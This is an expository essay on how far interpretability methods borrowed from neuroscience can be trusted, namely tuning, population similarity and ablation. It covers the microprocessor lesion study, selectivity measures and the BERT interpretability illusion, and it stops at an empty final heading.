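# Testing circuit explanations of neural networks: how far tuning, population similarity and ablation can be trusted

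## What was borrowed from neuroscience, and what a claim about mechanism asserts

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of an artificial neural network take part in a given behaviour, what each part does, and how the parts work together to produce the network's output. Its usual product is a circuit, a set of components and connections that researchers claim produces one specified behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Most of the methods have close counterparts in neuroscience, where they were used first. Physiologists recorded what single cells respond to, compared patterns of activity across many cells, and studied what an animal or a patient could no longer do after brain damage. Each of these methods can mislead researchers, whether they are studying brains or artificial networks.

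### Networks, transformers and one sentence

The smallest part of a network is a unit, which many authors call a neuron. It is a single number that the network computes by adding up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and passing the sum through a simple function. The value a unit takes on a particular input is its activation. Units sit in layers, and in the plainest design each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, write the step from one layer to the next as

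$$r^{(l)} = f\left(W^{(l)} r^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right)$$

where $r^{(l)}$ is the list of activations in layer $l$, $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights of the connections, $b^{(l)}$ is a list of constant offsets, and $f$ is usually a nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces every negative number with zero. Training sets the weights. An algorithm changes them a little at a time so as to reduce the network's error on a stock of examples, and no engineer decides what any one unit should respond to. Anyone who wants to know has to find out afterwards.

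Large language models are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text, using an architecture called the transformer. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers learned during training. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". An analyst wants to explain how the model produces that name rather than "John", which occurs more often in the text.

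Every token position has its own vector, and one layer after another adds something to it. This running total is the residual stream. Two sorts of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions: at the final word "to", a head gives every token so far a share of its attention, takes an average of those tokens' vectors weighted by the shares, transforms it, and adds the result to the vector at "to". A head with most of its share on "Mary" can in this way carry the name to the place where the model needs it. An MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately by the formula above, and its hidden values are the units of a language model. Leaving aside some rescaling, one full layer of a transformer comes to

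$$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{before}} + \sum_h a_h + m$$

with $a_h$ for the contribution of head $h$ and $m$ for that of the MLP layer. Since the contributions simply add up, an analyst can pick one out and take it away.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities, each proportional to the exponential of its score. The logit difference, or margin, is the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one. If "Mary" is the right answer and scores 15, while "John" scores 12, the margin is 3 and "Mary" is about twenty times as probable as "John" ($e^3 \approx 20$). The measure is popular because a component that favours names in general raises both scores equally and so doesn't change the margin. However, a smaller margin doesn't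 show which score changed, because it shrinks by the same amount whether the score for "Mary" falls by one point or the score for "John" rises by one.

Analysts intervene on a network in two main ways. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input. Activation patching copies a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. For instance, an analyst might take the activation from a sentence in which Mary gives the drink, where the right answer is "John", and copy it into the run on the sentence above.

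### Tuning, population comparison and lesions

*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reviews methods used in both neuroscience and the study of artificial networks. The oldest way of studying a single cell is to find its receptive field. In *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) defined this as the region of the retina, or of the visual field, where stimulation can influence the cell's firing. They lowered electrodes into the visual cortex of forty anaesthetised cats and shone patterns of light on a screen. Of the 303 cells they classified, 233 had fields they called simple, in which areas where light excited the cell lay beside areas where light suppressed it, with straight boundaries between them. Many of these cells responded best to a narrow slit of light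 at one particular angle, and turning the slit slightly usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. The way a cell's response varies with the stimulus is called its tuning, and the term is now also used for units in artificial networks.

Hubel and Wiesel could usually use the map of a simple field to predict, at least roughly, how the cell would respond to a shape they had not yet tried. This is a stronger result than a list of preferred stimuli. For the other 70 cells, which they called "complex", they could not make such predictions from maps made with small spots. They also noted that recording from cells one at a time does not show how a cell relates to its neighbours.

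In 1972, the British vision neuroscientist Horace Barlow generalized findings of this kind into a "neuron doctrine". Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces its five "dogmas", which Barlow himself called speculative. According to the fourth, perception corresponds to the activity of a small number of high-level neurons, each representing something about as complex as the meaning of a word. According to the fifth, a high firing rate in such a neuron means high certainty that its feature is present. Barlow held that an account of what single cells do and how they influence one another is "a complete enough description for functional understanding of the nervous system". The vision theorist David Marr agreed that nothing else in the brain monitors the cells' activity, but objected that the doctrine leaves out what problem the computation solves.

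The doctrine has a second life in machine learning. An experimenter on a network need not hunt for the best stimulus by trial and error, as Hubel and Wiesel had to. One can start from a random image $x$ and repeatedly change it in whatever direction raises the unit's activation $r$:

$$x \rightarrow x + \eta \frac{\partial r}{\partial x}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Barrett and colleagues describe what this procedure, activation maximisation, brings out in image classifiers: edges for units in early layers, more complex textures further on, and recognisable objects at the end, much as in the visual pathway of the brain. For some units in the middle no meaningful description can be found. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) sets the "cat neurons" of vision models and the "Golden Gate Bridge feature" of a language model beside the concept cells of the human brain, some of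 which respond to the Sydney Opera House or to Jennifer Aniston. All of these are what Barlow's fourth dogma would lead one to expect, though a handful of striking cases cannot show that most of a network, or most of a brain, works this way.

Neuroscientists had their own reasons to look beyond single cells. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* recounts that the same neurons in motor cortex were found to track both high-level properties of a movement, such as its trajectory, and low-level ones, such as muscle force. This fits poorly with the idea that each cell represents one variable. Comparing whole populations is difficult, however, because researchers can't tell which cell in one brain corresponds to which cell in another. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) faced an especially difficult version of this problem in *Matching categorical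 object representations in inferior temporal cortex of man and monkey*, because they wanted to compare two species and had single-cell recordings for the monkeys but brain scans for the humans.

Their solution was to compare the relations between responses rather than the responses themselves. Both species saw the same images. Within each species, the researchers computed how much the pattern of activity produced by each image (its representation) differed from the pattern for every other image. With 50 images that makes 1,225 pairs, however many cells or scanner readings were recorded. One can then correlate the two tables of differences. A high correlation means that images with similar representations in one system tend to have similar representations in the other. In the cortical region that Kriegeskorte and colleagues studied, the images fell into clusters by category, and the clusters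 matched between human and monkey. *Representational maps in the brain* traces the idea to psychological work on judgements of similarity. The method, representational similarity analysis, needs only two sets of responses to the same inputs, so researchers can also use it to compare two layers, two networks, or a network and a brain.

Lesioning is the oldest of the three borrowed methods. In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who had lost the ability to speak, found damage in the left frontal lobe, and concluded that the region served spoken language. Ablation in a network follows the same reasoning. Barrett and colleagues describe the usual experiment on an image classifier, in which researchers silence some units, run the test images again, and measure how far accuracy falls. Silencing a single neuron in an animal is hard, although techniques that control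 cells with light have begun to make it easier. Yang and Wang observe that in a network, the experimenter can lesion any set of units, switch them off only briefly, or cut only the connections between two groups.

### What a network allows that a brain does not

Barrett and colleagues list further advantages. The experimenter can record every unit at once on any input, has all the connection weights, and may also know every stimulus the network has received and the rule by which it learned from them. These advantages require access to the weights, which the makers of many commercial models do not release.

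Researchers can observe and edit much less of a brain than of an artificial network. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reports that a complete wiring diagram had only recently become feasible for any animal larger than the worm *C. elegans*, and that recordings of nearly every neuron existed only for that worm and the zebrafish. In mice, the largest reported recording covered about a million neurons at a time. Physiologists can stimulate or silence cells, but they have nothing like activation patching, which replaces one internal state exactly with another.

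Being able to repeat an experiment exactly matters as much as access. Cortical neurons are noisy, so a physiologist has to present a stimulus many times, or use a statistical model, to estimate a cell's response to it. A network's activations don't have this noise, so an analyst can run the same sentence through the network twice, once with the network intact and once with a head ablated, and attribute the whole difference to the ablation. A researcher can also train a second network from a different random start to see whether the same units appear again, which is impossible with the development of a cat. Yang and Wang recommend varying the training set-up in this way whenever a conclusion depends on it.

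Full access to a network's units and weights has not been enough to explain how it works. AlexNet, the image classifier that showed the potential of deep networks in 2012, had 60 million parameters in eight layers. Six years later, Barrett and colleagues wrote that how such networks come to their solutions was still not fully understood, and concluded that neuroscience needs better instruments but that these will not be sufficient. The same tools had already worked poorly on a microprocessor whose wiring engineers know completely. Networks may be harder to interpret than brains in one respect, since Mineault and colleagues cite evidence that networks' representations are more tangled. This is in line with superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units. An explanation of a network is therefore seldom wrong because data are missing, and more often because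 the researcher has drawn a conclusion that the data do not support.

### Four claims of increasing strength

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to set out which conclusions follow from which results. They state five principles and a preliminary one. Three of the five distinguish a weaker claim from a stronger one. One separates information that is merely represented from information that the computation uses, another separates a component's relevance from its role, and the third separates the roles of several components from their organisation. Together they give a scale of four claims. The example sentences below, including their figures, are invented, but they resemble sentences found in papers.

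1. Information is present. "A linear classifier recovers the repeated name from the activations of layer 5 with 96% accuracy."
2. The network uses it. "When we erase the repeated name from these activations and leave the rest intact, the logit difference falls by two thirds."
3. A component performs a stated operation. "This head attends to the name that has occurred only once and raises that name's score."
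4. The parts are organised in a stated way. "Early heads detect the repeated name, middle heads pass this on to later heads and turn their attention away from it, and the later heads copy the name that remains."

If a classifier can decode a name from a network's activations, the information is present in them, but later layers may not use it. Hu and colleagues cite a study of human vision by Grootswagers and colleagues (2018), who could decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the visual system. Only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object.

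Establishing the second claim requires changing the information and checking whether the behaviour changes as expected. Plain ablation falls short because it removes everything a component carries. A drop in the margin then shows that something in the component matters, but that may not be the repeated name. The invented sentence includes the claim that the rest of the activations stayed intact. Readers can fairly question whether the erasure was really so selective in any paper that makes this claim.

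Most overstatement probably happens at the third step. Suppose that ablating a head cuts the margin between the scores of "Mary" and "John" from 3 to 1. The head may copy "Mary" to the final position, hold down the score of "John", or have no direct effect on either score and only supply a signal, such as "this name has occurred before", that later heads depend on. All three accounts predict the drop, but other measurements can distinguish them. In the first case the score of "Mary" should fall, in the second the score of "John" should rise, and in the third the damage should disappear if the analyst holds the later heads at their normal activations. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state the operation first and then derive what should change, where, and what should stay the same. They add that the measured effect includes the rest of the network's response, since later components can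 partly make up for the loss (self-repair).

For the fourth claim they turn to an experiment on mice by Nuo Li and colleagues (2016). While a mouse waits to make a movement it has already planned, neurons in a frontal region of both hemispheres show activity that predicts the movement. Each hemisphere might maintain this activity by itself, both might hold it redundantly, or each might depend on the other. When Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, the activity there was disrupted but recovered soon after the silencing ended. When they silenced both sides, it had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. It seems that either hemisphere can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Showing this required comparing two interventions, chosen because the rival arrangements predicted different results. A single lesion would not have been enough, nor would a complete list of which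 neurons predict which movement.

In the philosophy of science, a mechanism usually consists of parts, the operation each performs, and the organisation through which they produce the behaviour. By that standard, researchers who claim to have found "the mechanism" of a behaviour are making the fourth claim, and evidence for the first two is not enough to support it. The scale ranks claims only by strength, so researchers need not test them in order. In many good studies, researchers begin with an ablation and only later examine what information the component carries, and Hu and colleagues expect researchers to go back and forth.

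Their remaining principles apply at every point on the scale. The preliminary one is that any result depends partly on how the researcher measured it. Activation patching, for example, can give different answers when the corrupted input or the score changes. The first and fifth concern the choice of what to study. A researcher who starts from single units or heads should treat that choice as a hypothesis and check afterwards whether the explanation holds under other conditions. Hu and colleagues point to work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed much the same over training and across model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. A claim about organisation should therefore specify whether it means "these five heads in this model" or "this procedure, in whichever heads perform it", because evidence from a second model can refute one without refuting the other.

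## Trying the tools on a machine whose workings are known

Researchers can rarely check whether an explanation of a brain or a trained network is right, because nobody knows the correct explanation. Engineers know how the machines they design work, so researchers can study such a machine with the methods of neuroscience and check their conclusions against its design.

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik proposed a test of this kind for molecular biology in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), following a schoolteacher's advice to try an approach first on a problem with a known solution. The problem was an old transistor radio with about a hundred parts. Lazebnik imagines biologists removing the parts one at a time, or firing metal particles at a supply of identical radios and sorting the radios by what goes wrong. One biologist finds that the music stops without the wire that joins an extendable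 rod to the rest of the radio, and names the rod the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere shows that some radios play without the rod but need a graphite object instead. The two camps argue until somebody finds a switch whose position determines which of the two a radio needs. (An engineer would probably have recognised two aerials for different wavebands.)

None of these imaginary experiments is faulty, but even a complete list of the parts, their connections and the effects of removing them wouldn't help the biologists repair a radio whose adjustable parts are out of tune. That fault doesn't change how the parts look or how they are wired. Lazebnik wanted biologists to adopt a quantitative language like the engineer's circuit diagram, which gives the value of each part as well as its connections.

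The radio was a thought experiment, and so was Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), in which a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged with a hammer and concludes that the video card is necessary for video. Two researchers later ran a real experiment of this kind on a simulated machine.

### The chip and what engineers know about it

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another group had stripped several chips with hot acid, photographed the silicon, and worked out how all 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches, were connected. From this wiring diagram they built a simulator that gives the state of every transistor at every moment.

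Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". Nobody played them, because the simulator was too slow and had no joystick. Instead, the chip started each game and ran it for ten seconds of simulated time.

Engineers explain the processor in layers. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into control signals, and carries it out, for instance by adding two numbers held in registers, which are small stores. The adding circuit is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. For every module, engineers know how the output depends on the inputs. Jonas and Kording asked whether the standard analyses would lead a researcher towards this description.

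### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

For the lesion study they broke each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, and counted a game as lost if the system failed to draw its first frame. Breaking any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for exactly one, while 1,565 made no difference. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

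The chip contains nothing about any game. Each game is a program, a list of instructions that the chip reads from memory, and the transistors perform simple operations that all programs use. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might well conclude, wrongly, that some of the 186 transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

Suppose that one transistor helps to carry a 1 from the fourth binary digit of a sum to the fifth. If it sticks, only some additions come out wrong. If Donkey Kong performs one of those additions before its first frame and the other two games don't, breaking the transistor stops only Donkey Kong, even though the transistor does the same job for any program that uses the carry. Whether it belongs to the 186 depends on how many games the experimenters ran, which ones they chose, how long they ran them, and what they counted as failure.

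Jonas and Kording therefore call the finding "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would extend to other games. In the 2016 preprint of *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* they wrote that one might conclude such transistors were "uniquely responsible" for a game. In the published version they changed this to "uniquely necessary", which is closer to what a lesion can show. Even that holds only for these three games and this test. To explain what a transistor is for, a researcher has to identify the operation it performs, which can't be determined just from knowing which games fail without it.

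### Tuning and population activity

Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a "spike", the electrical pulse of a nerve cell. They plotted how often each transistor had spiked in the preceding 100 time steps against the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn. A few transistors showed strong tuning, some with a single clear peak. They display five of these, and know from the chip's design that none is directly related to pixel brightness. They suspect that the tuning reflects different stages of the game. If one stage has a darker picture and also makes the processor run different instructions, a transistor used by those instructions will seem to respond to darkness. Plotting more pixels from the same game would make the curve smoother but wouldn't reveal the error. To do that, an experimenter would have to change the brightness while leaving the program's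 other work unchanged.

Several further analyses used many transistors together. One used an algorithm to group the transistors around three registers by their wiring. It separated them into those that hold a stored value, those that mostly act as inverters (turning 1 into 0 and 0 into 1), and those that connect the registers to a shared line. This was a partial success, because the groups match real differences in use. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so a neuroscientist who took the groups for cell types would be mistaken. The grouping also doesn't show what the machine does with its registers.

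The next two results closely resembled recordings from brains. Among 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that treated the transistors as independent was bad at predicting how many would switch together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in nerve cells and have often hoped to learn from it how the cells interact. In the chip it arises from very simple interactions, so the pattern alone can't identify what kind of interactions produced it. When Jonas and Kording averaged the switching over regions of the chip, as an electrode averages over many cells, they found rhythms that differed from region to region. The power of these signals also fell with frequency in a way that many take as a sign that a brain keeps itself near a tipping point. Engineers know that these rhythms are by-products of repetitive computation, and their frequencies and locations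 reveal little about where information flows.

Neuroscientists often use Granger causality to study the flow of information. A signal X "Granger-causes" a signal Y if the past of X improves the prediction of Y beyond what the past of Y already allows. Jonas and Kording could check individual results against the known circuit. The analysis correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that collects results, and that the instruction decoder influences the status bits. But in Donkey Kong it also showed a link between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers. Granger causality measures prediction, so two parts that follow a common signal may predict each other without either influencing the other.

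Finally, Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six patterns over time and compared each with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern followed the chip's clock, another the opposite phase of the clock, and a third the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The chip depends on all three signals, but they explain very little, because the clock runs during every operation and can't be used to tell addition from any other.

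### Whether the chip is a fair test

According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), some of the audience at an early presentation of the study said they had thought of the same idea years before, and others told Jonas that it attacked a straw man. In a public question session, *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), Jonas said that many neuroscientists accepted the criticism of every method except the one they used themselves.

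Part of the complaint is that a game uses much of the chip at once, so a lesion can spoil it in many ways. Jonas and Kording concede that lesions would have meant more if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation, but reply that neuroscientists can hardly ever get an animal to perform a task that narrow. Analysts of language models can come closer by comparing two sentences that differ in one name, which holds most of the computation constant. The study is therefore a weaker argument against careful comparisons like this than against the usual ablation experiment on an image classifier, which uses a mixed set of test images. But a narrow task doesn't rule out the Donkey Kong error. An attention head that a model needs for completing names may do something much more general, and an analyst who tests only names will not find out.

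Science News quotes Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, calling the analogy between the chip and the brain "provocative, but misleading". A small team designed the chip, whereas the brain evolved and has spare circuits that can take over when others fail. A computer's software is separate from its hardware, but a brain changes physically as it learns.

Trained networks are more like the brain than the chip in most of these respects. Their weights determine what they compute, as a program does for the chip. A unit in a network trained for a single task could therefore be specific to that task in a way that no transistor is specific to a game. Large language models differ less from the chip, because they use the same weights for thousands of tasks and the prompt determines which one they perform.

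Redundancy makes lesions harder to interpret. Jonas named the recovery of function after damage as the biggest problem with lesions in complex organisms. The chip was an easier case in that respect, because nothing in it adapts when a transistor breaks.

These differences limit the study to providing counterexamples. It shows that a unit can have a clear tuning curve without a corresponding role, and that a part can be necessary for one tested behaviour without being specialised for it. Inferring a role directly from either measurement is therefore invalid in any system without a further premise about that system. The study can't show that tuning curves or lesions will fail in a brain or a network.

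### What better experiments recover

A third reply is that the experimenters could have done better. Kording agreed to a surprising extent in the slides of a talk, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?* For lesions, Kording proposed using targeted instructions instead of whole games, switching transistors both on and off, and choosing stimulation that affects only a few other parts; for tuning, running many programs and relating activity to the instructions. Compressing activity into patterns would need far more data from more varied states. Kording wrote "No idea!" as the advice after the slides on correlations, rhythms and Granger causality.

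Some of this has since had a trial on the same chip. Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, forced one transistor at a time at a chosen moment and compared every other transistor with an undisturbed run, for half a clock cycle only. The effect of transistor $i$ on transistor $j$ is then

$$\text{effect}_{i \to j} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left| x_j^{(i\ \text{forced})} - x_j^{(\text{normal})} \right|\,\right]$$

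where $x_j$ is the state of transistor $j$ and the average runs over the 30 steps of the half cycle. They counted $i$ as a cause of $j$ whenever this was above zero. The short window keeps out most of the indirect consequences, which the first-frame test had lumped together.

The two influential transistors that Wang and Kording illustrate had similar effects in all three games, as an engineer would expect of parts that do the same job for every program. Their effects varied over time, though, and one of them, which acts on the clock line, changed many other transistors at one moment and hardly any at an earlier one. When Wang and Kording tested a third transistor, it had no effect on any other, despite its wired connections. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024), which lists the chip among test cases for methods that infer causes from data, also notes that the physical connections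 are not enough to establish what causes what.

Wang and Kording used the results of these interventions as labels to train a network to recognise causal pairs from undisturbed recordings. They tested it on transistors and periods it had not seen, and scored each method by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the pairs. In one stretch of the recording, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs were causal, so random guessing would score about 0.01 there. On Donkey Kong, the trained network scored 0.48 on average, while correlation and Granger causality each scored 0.13. The network did about as well on the other two games, which it had not been trained on.

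The gap is much smaller on another common score, the area under the ROC curve, where correlation got 0.87 and the trained network 0.97. This is because a method can score well on it even when most of the pairs it picks out are wrong.

So the third reply is partly right, because precise interventions recover facts that passive recording missed, and these facts carry over from one game to another. But the interventions yield only a map of short-range influences. Somebody still has to group the transistors into gates and the gates into an adder, and Jonas and Kording admit that they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect them.

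### Networks as the testing ground

The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay also worries about untested tools, but argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) that artificial networks are better suited to testing them than a microprocessor. Like brains, these networks have many simple units working in parallel on a learned task, as the tools presuppose. A network needn't work as the brain does, so long as it meets the assumptions of the tool being tested. Most networks have no internal noise or natural rhythms, so they are a poor place to test tools that analyze either. For other tools, experimenters have full access to the network, so they can't blame a gap in the explanation on a region they failed to record. Lindsay cites early results of such testing, including evidence that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance.

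The obvious drawback is that nobody knows how a trained network works either, though Lindsay considers this an advantage. Analysts who know the right answer may reach it partly through that knowledge and credit the method. They are also likely to build test cases with the tidy mechanisms they already have in mind, which favours methods that find tidy mechanisms. Uncovering a mechanism nobody had thought of is a harder test of a method.

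The microprocessor study partly supports this. Jonas and Kording chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, and they could label the patterns only because they had a list of 25 signals with known purposes. Without the list, they would have seen the clock as just another unexplained oscillation.

Lindsay proposes "experimentally-validated understanding" as a substitute for a known answer. The analyst uses the tool to form an account of the network, derives a new experiment from that account, and carries it out. Results fall into four grades, from lowest to highest: null or uninterpretable results, results that give some intuition but suggest no experiment, results that suggest a definite experiment, and results that the experiment confirms.

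Lindsay illustrates this with an imagined network that classifies handwritten digits despite several kinds of visual noise. The analyst tries to split a layer's activity into patterns that vary with the digit and patterns that vary with the noise. If the split fails, the result is inconclusive. If it succeeds, the analyst has a plausible explanation, that the network keeps the two apart, but so far only observational evidence for it. The analyst then rebuilds the layer's activity without the noise patterns and measures accuracy. If the explanation is right, the digit information should remain intact and accuracy should rise. Lindsay also wants researchers to fix the list of tools and networks beforehand and report every outcome, since a tool looks more reliable than it is when failures go unreported.

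Requiring a new experiment is a good safeguard against explanations that are persuasive but wrong. Lindsay quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". However, a confirmed prediction supports only the parts of the account that the prediction depended on. In the digit example, better accuracy would support the claim that the layer separates noise from digits, but it would not show how later layers recognise a 7.

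The procedure also does not readily reveal what a tool has missed. Jonas and Kording could see that Granger causality had overlooked the accumulator's influence in Pitfall because they already knew about it. In a trained network, an analyst who has overlooked a component may never devise an experiment that involves it, and every prediction may still come true. To measure how often a method misses things, researchers still need some cases with known answers, such as networks into which they have built a circuit they designed.

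## Measuring what a unit responds to, and whether well-tuned units matter

Researchers often begin explaining a circuit by finding which inputs activate a single unit, although they disagree about whether single units are the right thing to measure. A network's activations can be recorded exactly, so mistakes come from the choice of inputs and from reducing thousands of activations to a short description. Even a correct description does not show whether the unit matters to what the network does.

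### From recordings to a description

The analyst chooses a set of inputs, such as 10,000 photographs or 100,000 sentences, runs the network on all of them, and records the unit's activation on each. In an image classifier, "unit" usually means a whole feature map, which is the grid of values the network produces by applying the same weights at every position in the image. The analyst averages the grid or takes its largest value to get one number per image.

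The analyst then has to summarise these numbers. A tuning curve plots the activation against one property of the input, such as the angle of a line. A list of strongest examples shows the ten or twenty inputs that activated the unit most. Activation maximisation, which Barrett and colleagues describe, produces a synthetic input that activates the unit more strongly than any real one. A person or another model can also write a description such as "dogs" or "dates", which the analyst can score by how well it predicts the activations.

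Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the search for the best description as

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C} \ \text{sim}(f, c)$$

where $f(x)$ is the unit's activation on input $x$, $c(x)$ is the probability that the concept is present in $x$, $C$ is a list of candidate concepts, and $\text{sim}$ is some measure of how well the two agree. The labels $c(x)$ come from human annotators or from another model.

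The choice of measure can decide whether a description looks good. In one simulation, Yan and colleagues count a unit as "on" for the 5% of inputs that activate it most, and compare it with a fairly common concept and a rare one. These scores follow from the proportions they chose:

| Measure | Concept in 5% of inputs | Concept in 0.1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of inputs on which unit and concept agree | 96% | 95% |
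| Recall: share of the concept's inputs that turn the unit on | 60% | 90% |
| Precision: share of "on" inputs that contain the concept | 60% | 1.8% |
| Overlap: inputs with both, divided by inputs with either | 43% | 1.8% |

The rare concept is a bad description of this unit, because more than 98% of the inputs that turn the unit on don't contain it. Accuracy barely reflects this, because even a concept that never occurred would match the unit on the 95% of inputs that leave it off. A single score for a description is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure it is and how common the concept was.

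### The selectivity index

To compare many units, researchers need a number for how selective each one is. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted one from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean over all other classes. A unit that averages 3.0 on pictures of dogs and 1.0 on everything else scores $(3.0 - 1.0)/(3.0 + 1.0) = 0.5$. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one. It assumes activations are never negative, as in networks that replace negative values with zero.

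The index ignores the size of the activations, so a unit with means of 0.003 and 0.001 also scores 0.5, though its activations are a thousand times smaller than the dog unit's. Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score. A unit that separates the classes perfectly into two groups can also score low. If it averages 3.0 on five of ten classes and 0 on the other five, the mean of "the rest" is 1.33 and the index is only 0.38, lower than the dog unit's. To allow for such units, Morcos and colleagues repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much information the activation carries about the class in general, and got similar results.

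### Curve detectors

The most careful tuning study of an artificial network is probably *Curve Detectors* (2020), by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues. It concerns ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each unit responds to curved edges facing a particular direction, and together they cover all directions. Like others before them, the researchers synthesised preferred images and collected strong natural examples, but they also drew artificial curves of varying angle and radius. As a curve turned, one unit's response faded and the next unit's grew. The researchers also sorted images from the whole range of activations by hand, and found that strong activations nearly always came with a curve, while weaker ones often came with imperfect curves or something else.

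In a follow-up, some of the same researchers used the weights to work out how earlier line detectors combine into a curve detector. They then set weights by hand to build imitations that behaved much like the originals. This evidence goes well beyond a tuning curve, because each measurement could have contradicted the others. The description also predicted responses to drawings the network had never processed, as Hubel and Wiesel's maps of simple cells did for new shapes.

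Curves are unusually well suited to this treatment because an analyst can rotate one by ten degrees without changing the rest of the picture. Nobody knows how to vary the topic of a sentence in such controlled steps. Curve detectors also show how narrow the class index is. Curves occur in dogs, cups and cars, so a unit that detects them will tend to score low on selectivity for any class, however sharply it is tuned to curves.

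### Descriptions that change with the inputs

Most descriptions of units in language models rest on much less, often only on the strongest examples from one collection of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how this can go wrong. BERT is a language model that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and they treated each of these numbers in the final layer as a neuron. (In a transformer this is a coordinate of the residual stream, and so differs from a hidden value of an MLP layer.)

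Among 164,246 questions from Quora, those that activated neuron 221 most asked about the meaning of songs. In the same model, the Wikipedia sentences that activated it most described dated events, such as a plan announced in June 2006 for a football stadium. The top sentences from novels described people pulling documents, business cards or walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. An analyst with only the Quora questions would have reported that the neuron responds to songs, and could have shown ten convincing examples.

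To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set contained the strongest examples for a neuron, the strongest for a random direction (a random weighted combination of all 768 numbers), or sentences drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons and 27 of the 33 for random directions, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of text.

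The result for random directions matters most here because, if an arbitrary mixture of neurons looks as meaningful as a single neuron, a clear pattern in a neuron's strongest examples is no evidence that the neuron is a special part of the network. Bolukbasi and colleagues propose a mainly geometric explanation. BERT gives similar vectors to sentences on similar topics, and each collection of text occupies its own region of the space of possible vectors. The sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be close together, and sentences that are close together usually share a topic. In a different collection, the furthest sentences lie elsewhere in the space. Annotators who see patterns that aren't there add to the effect.

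Some directions keep part of their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested pairs of neurons and words, and in the novels, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily along the neuron's range for 27% of the pairs. This happened in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages for 7.4% of the pairs. To find out whether a neuron's meaning holds across datasets, analysts need inputs from several sources and a comparison with random directions.

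*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly addresses this concern. It uses the Pile, a large mixture of smaller text collections, and the strongest examples for every neuron it examines come from at least two of those collections. It also studies only neurons that promote one particular next token, which are more likely to behave consistently than neurons in general. But two collections are a modest test, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

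Even with a good mixture of inputs, the examples that activate a unit most strongly are a tiny sample. Ten questions out of 164,246 are only 0.006%. A unit might reach its maximum on song titles and half its maximum on a thousand other things. Because moderate activations are much more frequent, they could account for most of the unit's influence on the network. To address this, researchers can take examples from every level of activation, as was done for the curve detectors, and check whether the description still fits.

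### How stable a description is

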